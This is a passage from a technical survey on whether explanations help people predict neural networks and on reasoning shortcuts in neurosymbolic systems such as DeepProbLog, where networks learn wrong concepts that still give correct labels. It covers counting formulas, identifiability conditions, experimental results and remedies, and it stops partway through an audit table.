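Larger studies have tested explanations for end-to-end networks. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 workers to predict how a network would respond to questions about images. Showing workers attention maps or the network's confidence in its top five answers made no statistically significant difference. Practice did help, and workers who were told after each of 50 examples whether the network had answered correctly became 13 points better at predicting its failures, reaching about 76 percent. When the task was to predict the exact answer, such feedback raised their accuracy from 21 to 51 percent.

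The workers who received feedback had learned the network's tendencies, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. An attention map for a single question does not reveal such a tendency. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the task themselves and found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result, with 90 participants and about 10,500 predictions. Participants who saw explanations were better at predicting whether the network would be right, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions the network got wrong, where a warning matters most. However, some groups also saw human-written object labels and descriptions from the dataset, which can help someone judge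 whether a question is difficult without revealing anything about the network.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which people estimated ages from photographs with the help of a model. Seeing the model's estimate made them more accurate. Seeing which parts of the photograph had supposedly mattered did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the model, even when those parts had been chosen at random.

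These results do not apply directly to module networks, because a single heat map shows where a network attended but not for what purpose. A module network names each map, such as "find the circle", so a person can check whether the map fits the name. No study described here tests whether people do check, or whether they notice when one module performs another module's step.

### Do people benefit from correct rules?

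Explanations made of logical rules avoid the problem of faithfulness if no neural network is involved, so they can show how well people use a correct explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, using rules that a program had learned. One rule translates roughly as "make a move that gives you two lines you could complete next turn and leaves your opponent with none". Short rules that were easy to apply helped people play better than those who learned without any rules, while rules that were too complex or required too many mental steps made people play worse than that group.

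Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested ways to shorten such explanations. Their 99 participants learned to classify invented kinds of flower, mushroom and cactus. For each kind, they saw two examples with an explanation from an answer set program, such as why a cactus grows slowly, and then classified six new ones without help. Some explanations merged details that lead to the same conclusion, so that "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". Others left out details that all the examples shared.

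Merging details made the participants more accurate. Those whose explanations were both merged and shortened also answered faster than those who saw the full explanation. Leaving out details without merging any did not significantly improve accuracy. Every group received some explanation, so the study cannot show how much an explanation helps compared with none.

The better explanations helped participants, who were nonetheless no more confident with them and did not rate them as more useful. In the Stack-NMN study, large differences in perceived clarity came with no clear difference in prediction. Both results are a reason to test explanations by what people can do with them rather than by asking whether people like them.

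## How can a logic program give right answers from wrong concepts?

A DeepProbLog program derives its answer only from the concepts it displays, but those concepts come from a neural network that is usually trained on final answers alone. The network can learn meanings for the concepts that don't match their names, and the program can still give accurate answers that obey the rules. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

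### Two shortcuts

Suppose the training data for MNIST addition contain only two kinds of example, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that reads every digit correctly gets both sums right. So does a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading these four digits fit the training data, and only one of them is correct. The mistake appears when a user asks for a new sum such as 4 + 2, for which the second network's program would answer 7 instead of 6.

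This shortcut exists because the training data leave out most sums. The driving rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" allows a shortcut even when the data leave out nothing. Take the car from earlier, whose network also reports a red light for every pedestrian, and suppose that it never reports a pedestrian:

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Decision under the normal rule | Decision in an emergency |
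|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | go (right) | go (right) |
| red light | red light | stop (right) | go (right) |
| pedestrian | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| both | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |

Under the normal rule, all four decisions are right, but the program's explanation for stopping is sometimes false. A person could notice this only by comparing the explanation with what is on the road.

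The last column applies the earlier emergency exception, which lets an ambulance pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. Testing the network under the normal rule would not have revealed the danger.

Further training can spread the confusion to other concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe adding a "stop sign" concept and a rule that the car must stop for it. The network may then learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, since both lead to the same decision.

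### Why more data may not help

Training rewards the concept extractor only for making the correct label probable. A concept vector is a complete set of concept values, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules give several concept vectors the same label, incorrect extractors can also reach the maximum likelihood, so the concepts are not statistically identifiable from the labels.

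Suppose an extractor is always correct, and two concept vectors have the same label. If we change the extractor to output the second vector whenever it should output the first, every label keeps the same probability. Labelled examples therefore can't distinguish the changed extractor from the original, even if they are unlimited and free of errors.

The proof assumes that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts. In practice, some mappings are easier to learn than others, and one that confuses pedestrians with traffic lights may be harder to learn because the two look different. The result therefore shows that the training objective does not penalize a shortcut, but not that training will produce one.

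Changing the logic system doesn't remove the problem either. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning treat uncertain concepts differently, but once the network is certain of its concepts, the same label follows in all four. Any shortcut in which the network is certain of its concepts is therefore a shortcut in all of them.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting these shortcuts. Let g be the true concept vector, α(g) the one that the network predicts, and β the rule that turns a concept vector into a label. A mapping α fits the training data if it gives the right label for every g that occurs in them:

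```
shortcuts = Σ over all α of  1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ]  −  1
```

The bracket equals 1 for each mapping that fits and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 excludes the correct mapping, α(g) = g, from the count.

The formula becomes simpler if the extractor can learn any mapping and the training data contain every concept vector. The extractor can then replace each vector with any vector that has the same label. If n_y vectors have the label y, there are n_y choices for each of them:

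```
shortcuts = Π over all labels y of  (n_y)^(n_y)  −  1
```

Under the rule "C1 or C2", where each concept is 0 or 1, the vectors (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give the label 1, and only (0,0) gives the label 0. There are therefore 3³ × 1¹ − 1 = 26 shortcuts.

Fewer mappings fit the labels if the extractor reads each concept from its own part of the input, such as C1 from the left image and C2 from the right. Suppose all four combinations occur in training. The label for (0,0) is 0, so the extractor must read a 0 as 0 in both images. The label for (1,0) is 1, and the extractor already reads the right image as 0, so it must read a 1 in the left image as 1. By the same argument, the label for (0,1) means it must read a 1 in the right image as 1, so only the correct mapping remains.

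If only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, the extractor must still read each 0 correctly, but it needs to read at least one of the two images in (1,1) as 1 to get the label right. This allows two shortcuts: always reading the left image as 0, or always reading the right image as 0.

| Rule | How the extractor reads the input | Combinations in training | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 or C2 | all at once | all four | 26 |
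| C1 or C2 | each concept from its own part | all four | 0 |
| C1 or C2 | each concept from its own part | (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 |
| 2·C1 + C2 | all at once | all four | 0 |

The rule 2·C1 + C2 has no shortcuts because it gives each of the four vectors a different label (0, 1, 2 or 3). But each label determines both concepts, so training on these labels amounts to training on concept labels. Most useful rules lose information because they reduce many concepts to a few answers.

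The number of shortcuts grows very fast with the number of vectors per label. For complete MNIST addition, with an extractor that reads both images at once, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸. For BDD-OIA, the dataset of driving scenes with 21 concepts, the 2023 count is about 10⁹⁰³. The labels therefore determine very little about the concepts, though these counts don't measure how likely training is to end in a shortcut.

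The formula counts only shortcuts in which the network is certain about every concept. Under the rule "C1 or C2", a network that is certain that C1 is true can give C2 any probability, and the label 1 still has a probability of 1, so there are infinitely many uncertain shortcuts. In DeepProbLog, these are all mixtures of the counted ones, provided that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. Under those conditions, a count of zero means that there are no shortcuts of either kind.

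A computer can do the counting before anyone trains a network. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a tool for this as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks that have shortcuts. They applied it to two rules over three bits and varied the training data:

| Training data | AND of three bits | XOR of three bits |
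|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| one example | 48 (label 1) or 336 (label 0) | 192 |

These counts include the correct mapping and match an extractor that can reorder the bits and flip any of them. With all eight combinations, AND rules out flips but allows any order, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 mappings. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, so the answer stays the same if the extractor flips no bits or any two. This gives four ways of reading the bits for each order, or 24 mappings. A single AND example with the label 0 rules out very little, because it only shows that at least one bit is 0.

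### When is learning safe?

In 2023, Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth found a condition under which learning from labels is safe when one network reads each of k images separately, as in ordinary MNIST addition. As Marconato and colleagues explain it, a rule meets this condition, called k-unambiguity, if k copies of one value never give the same label as k copies of another.

Addition of two digits passes this test because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. A network that read every 3 as an 8 would answer 16 for a pair of 3s, and training would correct it. The XOR of two bits fails, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. A network that swaps 0 and 1 gets all four combinations right. (The XOR of three bits passes, since three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.)

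If a rule passes, the share of wrong concepts must approach zero as the share of wrong labels does. If it fails, a network can get every concept wrong and still get every label right. The guarantee for rules that pass weakens as the number of images, k, grows, because the bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error. Ignoring the constant, a label error of 1 percent guarantees a concept error of at most 10 percent for two images and 63 percent for ten. These are worst cases, and a trained network may do much better.

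The training data must also include sums that repeat a digit, such as 4 + 4. The example has only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, so the 60 readings remain possible even though the rule for addition is k-unambiguous.

An experiment in the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues agrees with this theory. They used MNIST addition and the XOR of three bits, with every combination in the training data. For each task, they trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 models of each kind that solved it almost perfectly. When the network read the whole input at once, every XOR model learned a shortcut, as did 82.9 to 100 percent of the addition models, depending on the system. No model learned one when the network read each bit or digit separately.

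A driving scene is harder to divide, because the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same picture. In 2024, Yang and colleagues (not the NeurASP researchers) described how bad a shortcut can be for extractors without such a restriction. They used a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out.

For "C1 or C2", the label 0 rules out three of the four vectors and the label 1 rules out one. If all four vectors are equally common, the average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The maximum is 3, reached when every label leaves a single vector, as with 2·C1 + C2. If the value is lower, an extractor can have a label loss of zero and an arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts, so it grows without limit as the extractor becomes more confident in wrong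 concepts. As with the counting formula, this shows that a bad extractor exists but not that training will produce one.

### Checking a set of rules for shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint problem. The unknowns are the names the network gives each kind of image, the training sums are the constraints, and any solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

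In one example, the images show the digits 0 to 3. The labels for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the labels for 1 and 2. If each digit must get a different label, eight of the 24 possible assignments satisfy both constraints. For instance, the network can swap 1 and 2, swap 0 and 3, or do both.

If two names in a valid solution can be swapped without breaking a constraint, there is a shortcut. But Takemura and colleagues show that a set of constraints can allow shortcuts even when every such swap breaks a constraint. Suppose there are three kinds of image, and each must be named with a number one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but shifting all three does not.

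A complete check has to search for every other solution, which Takemura and colleagues do with an answer set program. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but they prove that deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class that includes exact probabilistic inference.

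A few concept labels can sometimes identify the intended solution. In the example with eight solutions, learning the true value of the first image leaves two solutions, and learning the value of the second leaves one. In general, if there are k shortcuts and r possible values, identifying the intended solution takes at least log(k + 1) / log r labels, rounded up. For k = 7 and r = 4, the minimum is two. It takes at most one label for each kind of image on which the solutions disagree, which is four here.

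Most of this analysis assumes that the network never gives two kinds of image the same name, but the search program can also run without this assumption. The assumption matters in MNIST-Half, where the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the available names are 0 to 4. If each digit must have a different name, only the correct reading fits these sums. Without this requirement, the network could also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which still gives the right answers for the last two sums because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Networks trained on similar tasks do merge digits in this way, so a check that requires different names can miss shortcuts that occur in practice.

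### How often do trained systems learn wrong concepts?

The clearest measurements come from MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of MNIST addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. In either order, the pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over the possible labels or concepts:

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Study |
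|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | Marconato and colleagues |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
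| | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 | Marconato and colleagues |

In the 2023 experiment on MNIST-EvenOdd, the systems got most sums right and almost every digit wrong, even though the network read each image separately. In the runs shown in the paper, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three digit labels for all ten digits. One such mapping assigns the label "3" to 0, 1, 5 and 6, the label "5" to 2, 3, 7 and 8, and the label "7" to 4 and 9. With these labels, every training sum is correct even though every digit is wrong.

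Requiring the network to give the ten digits ten different names would not prevent it from learning wrong concepts in this task. Each training pair contains one digit below 5 and one that is 5 or higher, so the network could add 5 to every low digit and subtract 5 from every high one without changing any of the sums.

Multiplication can also leave a digit undetermined. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the products 0 × 1, 0 × 2 and 1 × 3. It scored 100 on the products but 37.6 on the digits. The digit 2 appears only in a product with 0, so the network can classify it as any digit and still get the product right.

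Low concept scores are harder to interpret on Kand-Logic, a task in which the system decides whether pictures of coloured shapes in a group share a pattern, such as each containing three different colours. The pattern can come from either shapes or colours, so a network can confuse the two and still answer correctly. A low concept score can result from this confusion or from poor recognition of shapes, and the score alone does not distinguish them. Poor recognition is an unlikely explanation on MNIST digits, because small networks easily learn to read them when the training data include the true digits.

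For the real driving scenes in BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues trained an extractor directly on the concept annotations and then applied the same rules. Its concept score was 60.3, so DeepProbLog's 39.4 is about 21 points below what this kind of network can reach. The errors this extractor still made may come from difficult images or from annotations that do not match them. For some actions, DeepProbLog gave the same concept vector to every scene.

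The network with better concepts made worse driving decisions, with a label score of 64.8 against DeepProbLog's 71.4. This may be because a network trained only on actions can use a concept to carry any information that helps predict the action, whatever the concept is called. A developer who chose the model with better driving decisions would have chosen the one with worse explanations.

Researchers cannot use BDD-OIA to test what happens under a new rule, because they cannot choose its scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a computer-generated replacement with the same concepts and rules. When they tested the trained systems with the emergency rule for an ambulance, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 80 to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72.

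One would expect wrong concepts to cause these drops, but they may not explain all of them. An end-to-end network, which has no written rules, fell much further, from 93 to 47. Another network that used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, fell only from 90 to 81. Good image features may therefore matter as much under a new rule as having the rule written down.

### What do shortcuts leave intact?

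A shortcut doesn't lower accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data, because the wrong concepts still lead to the right labels. Marconato and colleagues therefore say that shortcuts don't make these systems unusable. If a company only needs the sums of handwritten numbers, and the numbers keep coming from the same source, it may not matter whether the program identifies each digit correctly.

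A system that derives its answers from rules still follows those rules when its concepts are wrong. The ambulance that drives towards a pedestrian is following its emergency rule, because its network has labelled the scene as having a red light and no pedestrian.

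## What prevents or reveals wrongly learned concepts?

A reasoning shortcut survives training because it fits the labels as well as the correct concepts do. Developers can try to rule it out by changing the training examples, the rules, the network or the training objective. If the shortcut still fits equally well, they can train the system to assign lower confidence to the affected concepts, or test for wrongly learned concepts.

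### More informative examples and labels

A few more ordinary examples are sometimes enough to prevent wrongly learned concepts. A training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allows 60 readings of the four digits. Marconato and colleagues add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first of these sums forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2. But under the driving rule, extra street scenes cannot force the network to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

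The most direct remedy is to label some concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. Annotation is expensive, though. In the worst case, every combination of concepts needs labels, because a flexible network can learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and the wrong ones for the rest. Pretrained vision-language models can supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models misidentify even some basic concepts.

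If the rules link the concepts, labels for a few of them may determine the rest. Takemura and colleagues describe a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes the correct meaning of one concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until none is left. MNIST-EvenOdd has 35 shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately, and fixing the meanings of two digits removes them all. If the network reads 4 correctly, the training sum 4 + 6 determines 6, which determines 0, while 4 + 8 determines 8, which determines 2. No training sum mixes even and odd digits, so one odd digit, such as 9, also needs a label.

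Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, labelled every 4 and every 9 in this task. The concept score was still only 1 percent for DeepProbLog, 12 percent for Logic Tensor Networks and 22 percent for the semantic loss. No wrong reading of the digits fits both the sums and these labels, so the networks cannot have fitted all their training data. Training presumably got stuck on a reading that fits only part of the data. Ruling out every shortcut in theory therefore does not guarantee that training will find the correct concepts.

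### Stricter rules and additional tasks

Adding a rule can prevent a shortcut if the shortcut violates that rule. In the driving example, a programmer could add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would violate this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light, provided that the training data include such scenes. This method needs no extra labels, but someone has to notice which rule is missing. It can't be used in the addition example, because the rule there is already complete.

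Another option is to train the same concepts on several tasks. Returning to the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, we can count how many readings of the digits fit different labels:

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

The sum and the product both stay the same if the network reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, so the comparison is needed too, although Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading. Each task needs its own labels, and nobody has an efficient general method for finding a set of tasks that removes all shortcuts.

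### A separate extractor for each object

A network that processes each object separately cannot confuse one object's concepts with another's. It can also use the same weights for every object, so a label for one 4 helps it recognize 4s in every combination. But separate processing doesn't determine which name each object gets, and in MNIST-EvenOdd almost all the predicted digits were wrong despite it.

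The system also needs the location of each object. In a driving scene, this requires hand-drawn boxes or an object detector, which makes mistakes of its own.

### Extra terms in the training objective

Several remedies add a term to the objective and need no concept labels:

- **Reconstruction** trains a second network to redraw the input from the concepts. If the extractor calls both 2 and 5 "4", the second network cannot tell which digit to draw. If it merely swaps two digits, the drawing can still be perfect. The second network makes training slower, and redrawing a whole street scene is very hard.
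- **Entropy maximisation** rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often across a batch of images. It is cheap and discourages the network from using only three names for ten digits, but nothing ensures that the names are correct.
- **Contrastive learning** rewards the network for giving two versions of an image, such as a digit and a slightly shifted copy, the same concept, and for giving different images different ones. It works against merged concepts, like reconstruction, but is easier to train. The alterations must preserve the meaning, and turning a 6 upside down would not.
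- **Smoothing** prevents the network from becoming certain of any concept. This rules out shortcuts that require certainty, but if two concept vectors lead to the same label, the network can give each a probability of 0.5 and still predict the label with certainty.

These terms can conflict. Smoothing spreads probability over several concepts, while reconstruction and concept labels both push the network to commit to one.

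Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared some of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives concept F1 scores as percentages:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |

Entropy and labels probably work well together because they exclude different shortcuts. Entropy discourages merged digits, and a label for 4 or 9 excludes the shortcut that adds 5 to the low digits and subtracts 5 from the high ones. But the combination largely failed with the semantic loss.

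### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method ties each concept to labelled examples. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

```
P(concept c) = e^(−d_c²) / Σ over all concepts k of e^(−d_k²)

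d_c = distance from the image's point to the prototype of c
```

Suppose an image has squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the prototypes for 3, 5 and 8, and the other prototypes are far away. The probabilities of these three digits are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A rule program such as DeepProbLog uses them like any other network output.

In an ordinary network, the last layer can attach any name to any group of images. Prototypes tie the name "3" to the location of the labelled 3, which also affects what the network learns from unlabelled images. In one example with four animals, the rules classify animals as mammals, birds or fish, and an image of a dog lies near the "dog" prototype. The error signal is about 2.0 for "dog" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network, it would be about 1.0 for each of the four animals, regardless of how closely the image resembled them.

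Prototypes based on one labelled image per concept class raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 percent on Kand-Logic. They worked about as well with the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which scored 98 and 95 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd.

Part of this improvement comes from the labels rather than the prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary extractors on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them before adding the rules. DeepProbLog then scored 55 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd and 91 percent on Kand-Logic. The prototypes therefore made a large difference on the digits but hardly any on the coloured shapes.

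The method is sensitive to missing labels. DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic fell from 94 to 65 percent when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 percent when two had none. With no example to set a missing prototype, the system starts it near the average of the known ones.

The results on real driving scenes were much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from BDD-OIA for all 21 concepts. Concept F1 rose from 8 to 16 percent, but the standard deviation was 15 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The baseline is far below the 39.4 reported for DeepProbLog in 2023, so the two studies must have trained or scored it differently. The method did reduce the merging of concepts, as the share of concept values that the network never used fell from 82 to 35 percent.

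The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept all lie closest to the same prototype, even if that prototype is the wrong one. Under this assumption, one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The assumption is plausible for digits but much less so for street scenes, where two images with an obstacle on the road may have little else in common. This may be why the method helped so little there.

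*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept, and combines these examples with a stored set of the concept combinations that fit each training label.

### Rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules as a matrix. Each row is a rule, and each column is a statement or its negation, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". The network supplies a truth value between 0 and 1 for each statement about the images. A matrix calculation then works out how strongly each rule applies:

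```
strength of a rule = max(0, sum of its n conditions − (n − 1))
```

A forbidden situation is also a rule, whose conclusion z must stay false. In Takemura and Inoue's example, z follows if the label is 5 and the images are not a 2 and a 3. If the network gives the pair (2, 3) a value of 0.7, the first condition has the value 1 and the second 0.3, so z has the value 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3. The penalty is −ln(1 − 0.3), or about 0.36. Takemura and Inoue argue that linking individual statements to violations in this way makes it harder for the network to use partial truth values to satisfy a rule.

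They tested the method on MNIST-Half, first with its original four sums and then with more. Once 0 + 2 is included, the sums determine every digit. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly:

| System | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NeurASP, ordinary addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
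| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

With the original sums, the matrix method did not prevent the shortcut. Its score of 41.1 percent is close to the share of 0s and 1s among the test digits, which suggests that it classified those correctly and misclassified almost every 2, 3 and 4. It improved when more sums were available, but so did NeurASP.

The comparison with DeepProbLog is uninformative. Its score of 0.2 percent means it misread even the 0s and 1s, which the sums determine. Marconato and colleagues measured about 43 percent for DeepProbLog on the same task in 2024. The wording of the rules also matters. A rule that allows only the pair (2, 3) for the sum 5 penalizes the network just as labelling both digits would, and NeurASP did much better with 0 + 2 when its rules listed the digit pairs.

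The method looks better on another problem, in which a network satisfies a rule by never meeting its condition. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead gave the system the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none of the 6s, while the matrix method recognised 92.3 percent. However, DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7 percent. All these tests use digit images and rules without variables, so they do not show whether the method works for driving scenes or larger programs.

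### Why many systems cannot express their doubt

If the rules and data leave several readings open, an honest system would be unsure which one is right. Suppose a label says that exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is true, and nothing in the training data reveals which. The system should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Most extractors cannot do this, because they predict a separate probability for each concept and multiply them, as if the concepts were independent given the image:

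| A | B | Honest doubt | Independent, 0.5 each | Independent, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| true | true | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of the label | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, the label has probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. When a is strictly between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of 1 − b and b, which cannot both be 1, so the label's probability is below 1. It can reach 1 only if a and b are each 0 or 1. Training pushes the label's probability toward 1, so it also pushes the system to give one reading a probability near 1.

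*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on pairs of digits, each a 0 or a 1, labelled by whether they differed. All 20 networks learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence.

They also prove more generally that a system with independent concepts can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only if the shortcuts leave some concepts fixed and the others completely free. For example, the label might depend on A alone, so that B could be anything, but such rules are rarely useful.

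A programmer can get around the limit by adding facts to the program, such as an extra coin toss that decides which reading applies. But van Krieken and colleagues note that researchers usually test systems on fixed programs without such additions.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes that the independence assumption is a problem. Its experiments suggest that the assumption helps learning by keeping a network from settling too early on one of several acceptable answers. It also objects that earlier criticism by van Krieken and colleagues used a non-standard version of the semantic loss that left out negative examples.

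Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task in those experiments has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only if both images show a 1, so the network can learn 1s from those examples and then recognise 0s by elimination. When they repeated the task, the independent network identified 99.9 percent of the concepts correctly, compared with at most 76 percent for a network with one output for each combination of concepts. Both sides therefore seem right about their own examples, because independence is useful when the data determine the concepts and harmful when they do not.

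A more flexible network also needs a suitable training objective. With the usual objective, the network with one output per combination was still badly overconfident on the task with the swapped digits, with an average gap of 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The gap fell to 7 points when training instead rewarded the network for dividing probability equally among all combinations that fit the label.

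### Ensembles and diffusion models

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, get around the limit by training several extractors that disagree. Suppose one extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Each is confidently wrong about one of the two, but averaging their outputs gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. If both extractors recognise green lights, the average stays confident about those, so a user can see which concepts to distrust.

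BEARS trains the extractors one after another. For extractor t, it maximises:

```
log-probability of the correct label
  + γ₁ · (difference from the average of extractors 1 to t)
  + γ₂ · (uncertainty about the concepts)
```

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ determine how much disagreement and uncertainty count relative to accuracy. Without the reward for disagreement, several extractors might learn the same shortcut, and their average would be as overconfident as a single extractor.

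On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced the gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts and their accuracy from 69 to 37 points on familiar sums and from 87 to 38 points on new ones. An ordinary ensemble, which does not use the rules to encourage disagreement, reduced these gaps only to 64 and 77 points. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the gap for all concepts together from 84 to 58 points. The remaining gaps are large, so a user should not take the reported probabilities literally.

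BEARS can also be uncertain about concepts that the data leave unambiguous. On MNIST-Half, it was confident about 0 but uncertain about all the other digits, even though 0 + 1 = 1 leaves only one reading for 1. Training time also grows with the number of extractors, but five to ten were enough in these experiments.

A model's uncertainty about its concepts helps to decide which objects to label. On the Kand-Logic shapes, Marconato and colleagues had DeepProbLog request labels for the objects whose concepts it was least certain of. With BEARS, DeepProbLog recognised more than 90 percent of the concepts after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75 percent, no better than when objects were labelled at random, because its confidence was a poor guide to which concepts were wrong.

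Van Krieken and colleagues later proposed a neurosymbolic diffusion model, NeSyDM, which needs only one extractor. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them step by step, taking into account those already revealed. In the example with A and B, it could reveal A as true with probability 0.5 and then reveal B as false, because exactly one of them is true. Revealing both in the same step would bring back the old problem, because each step still treats the hidden concepts as independent. That independence within each step lets NeSyDM reuse fast inference methods that rely on it. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in the quality of its confidence and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar data, though it too takes a lot of computation to run.

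### How to audit a system

An audit can start before training, with a search for shortcuts in the rules. Takemura and colleagues ran their search on eight tasks, and it took about half a second or less on each. These are six of them:

| Task | Concepts | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if all names must differ | Concepts fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
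| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
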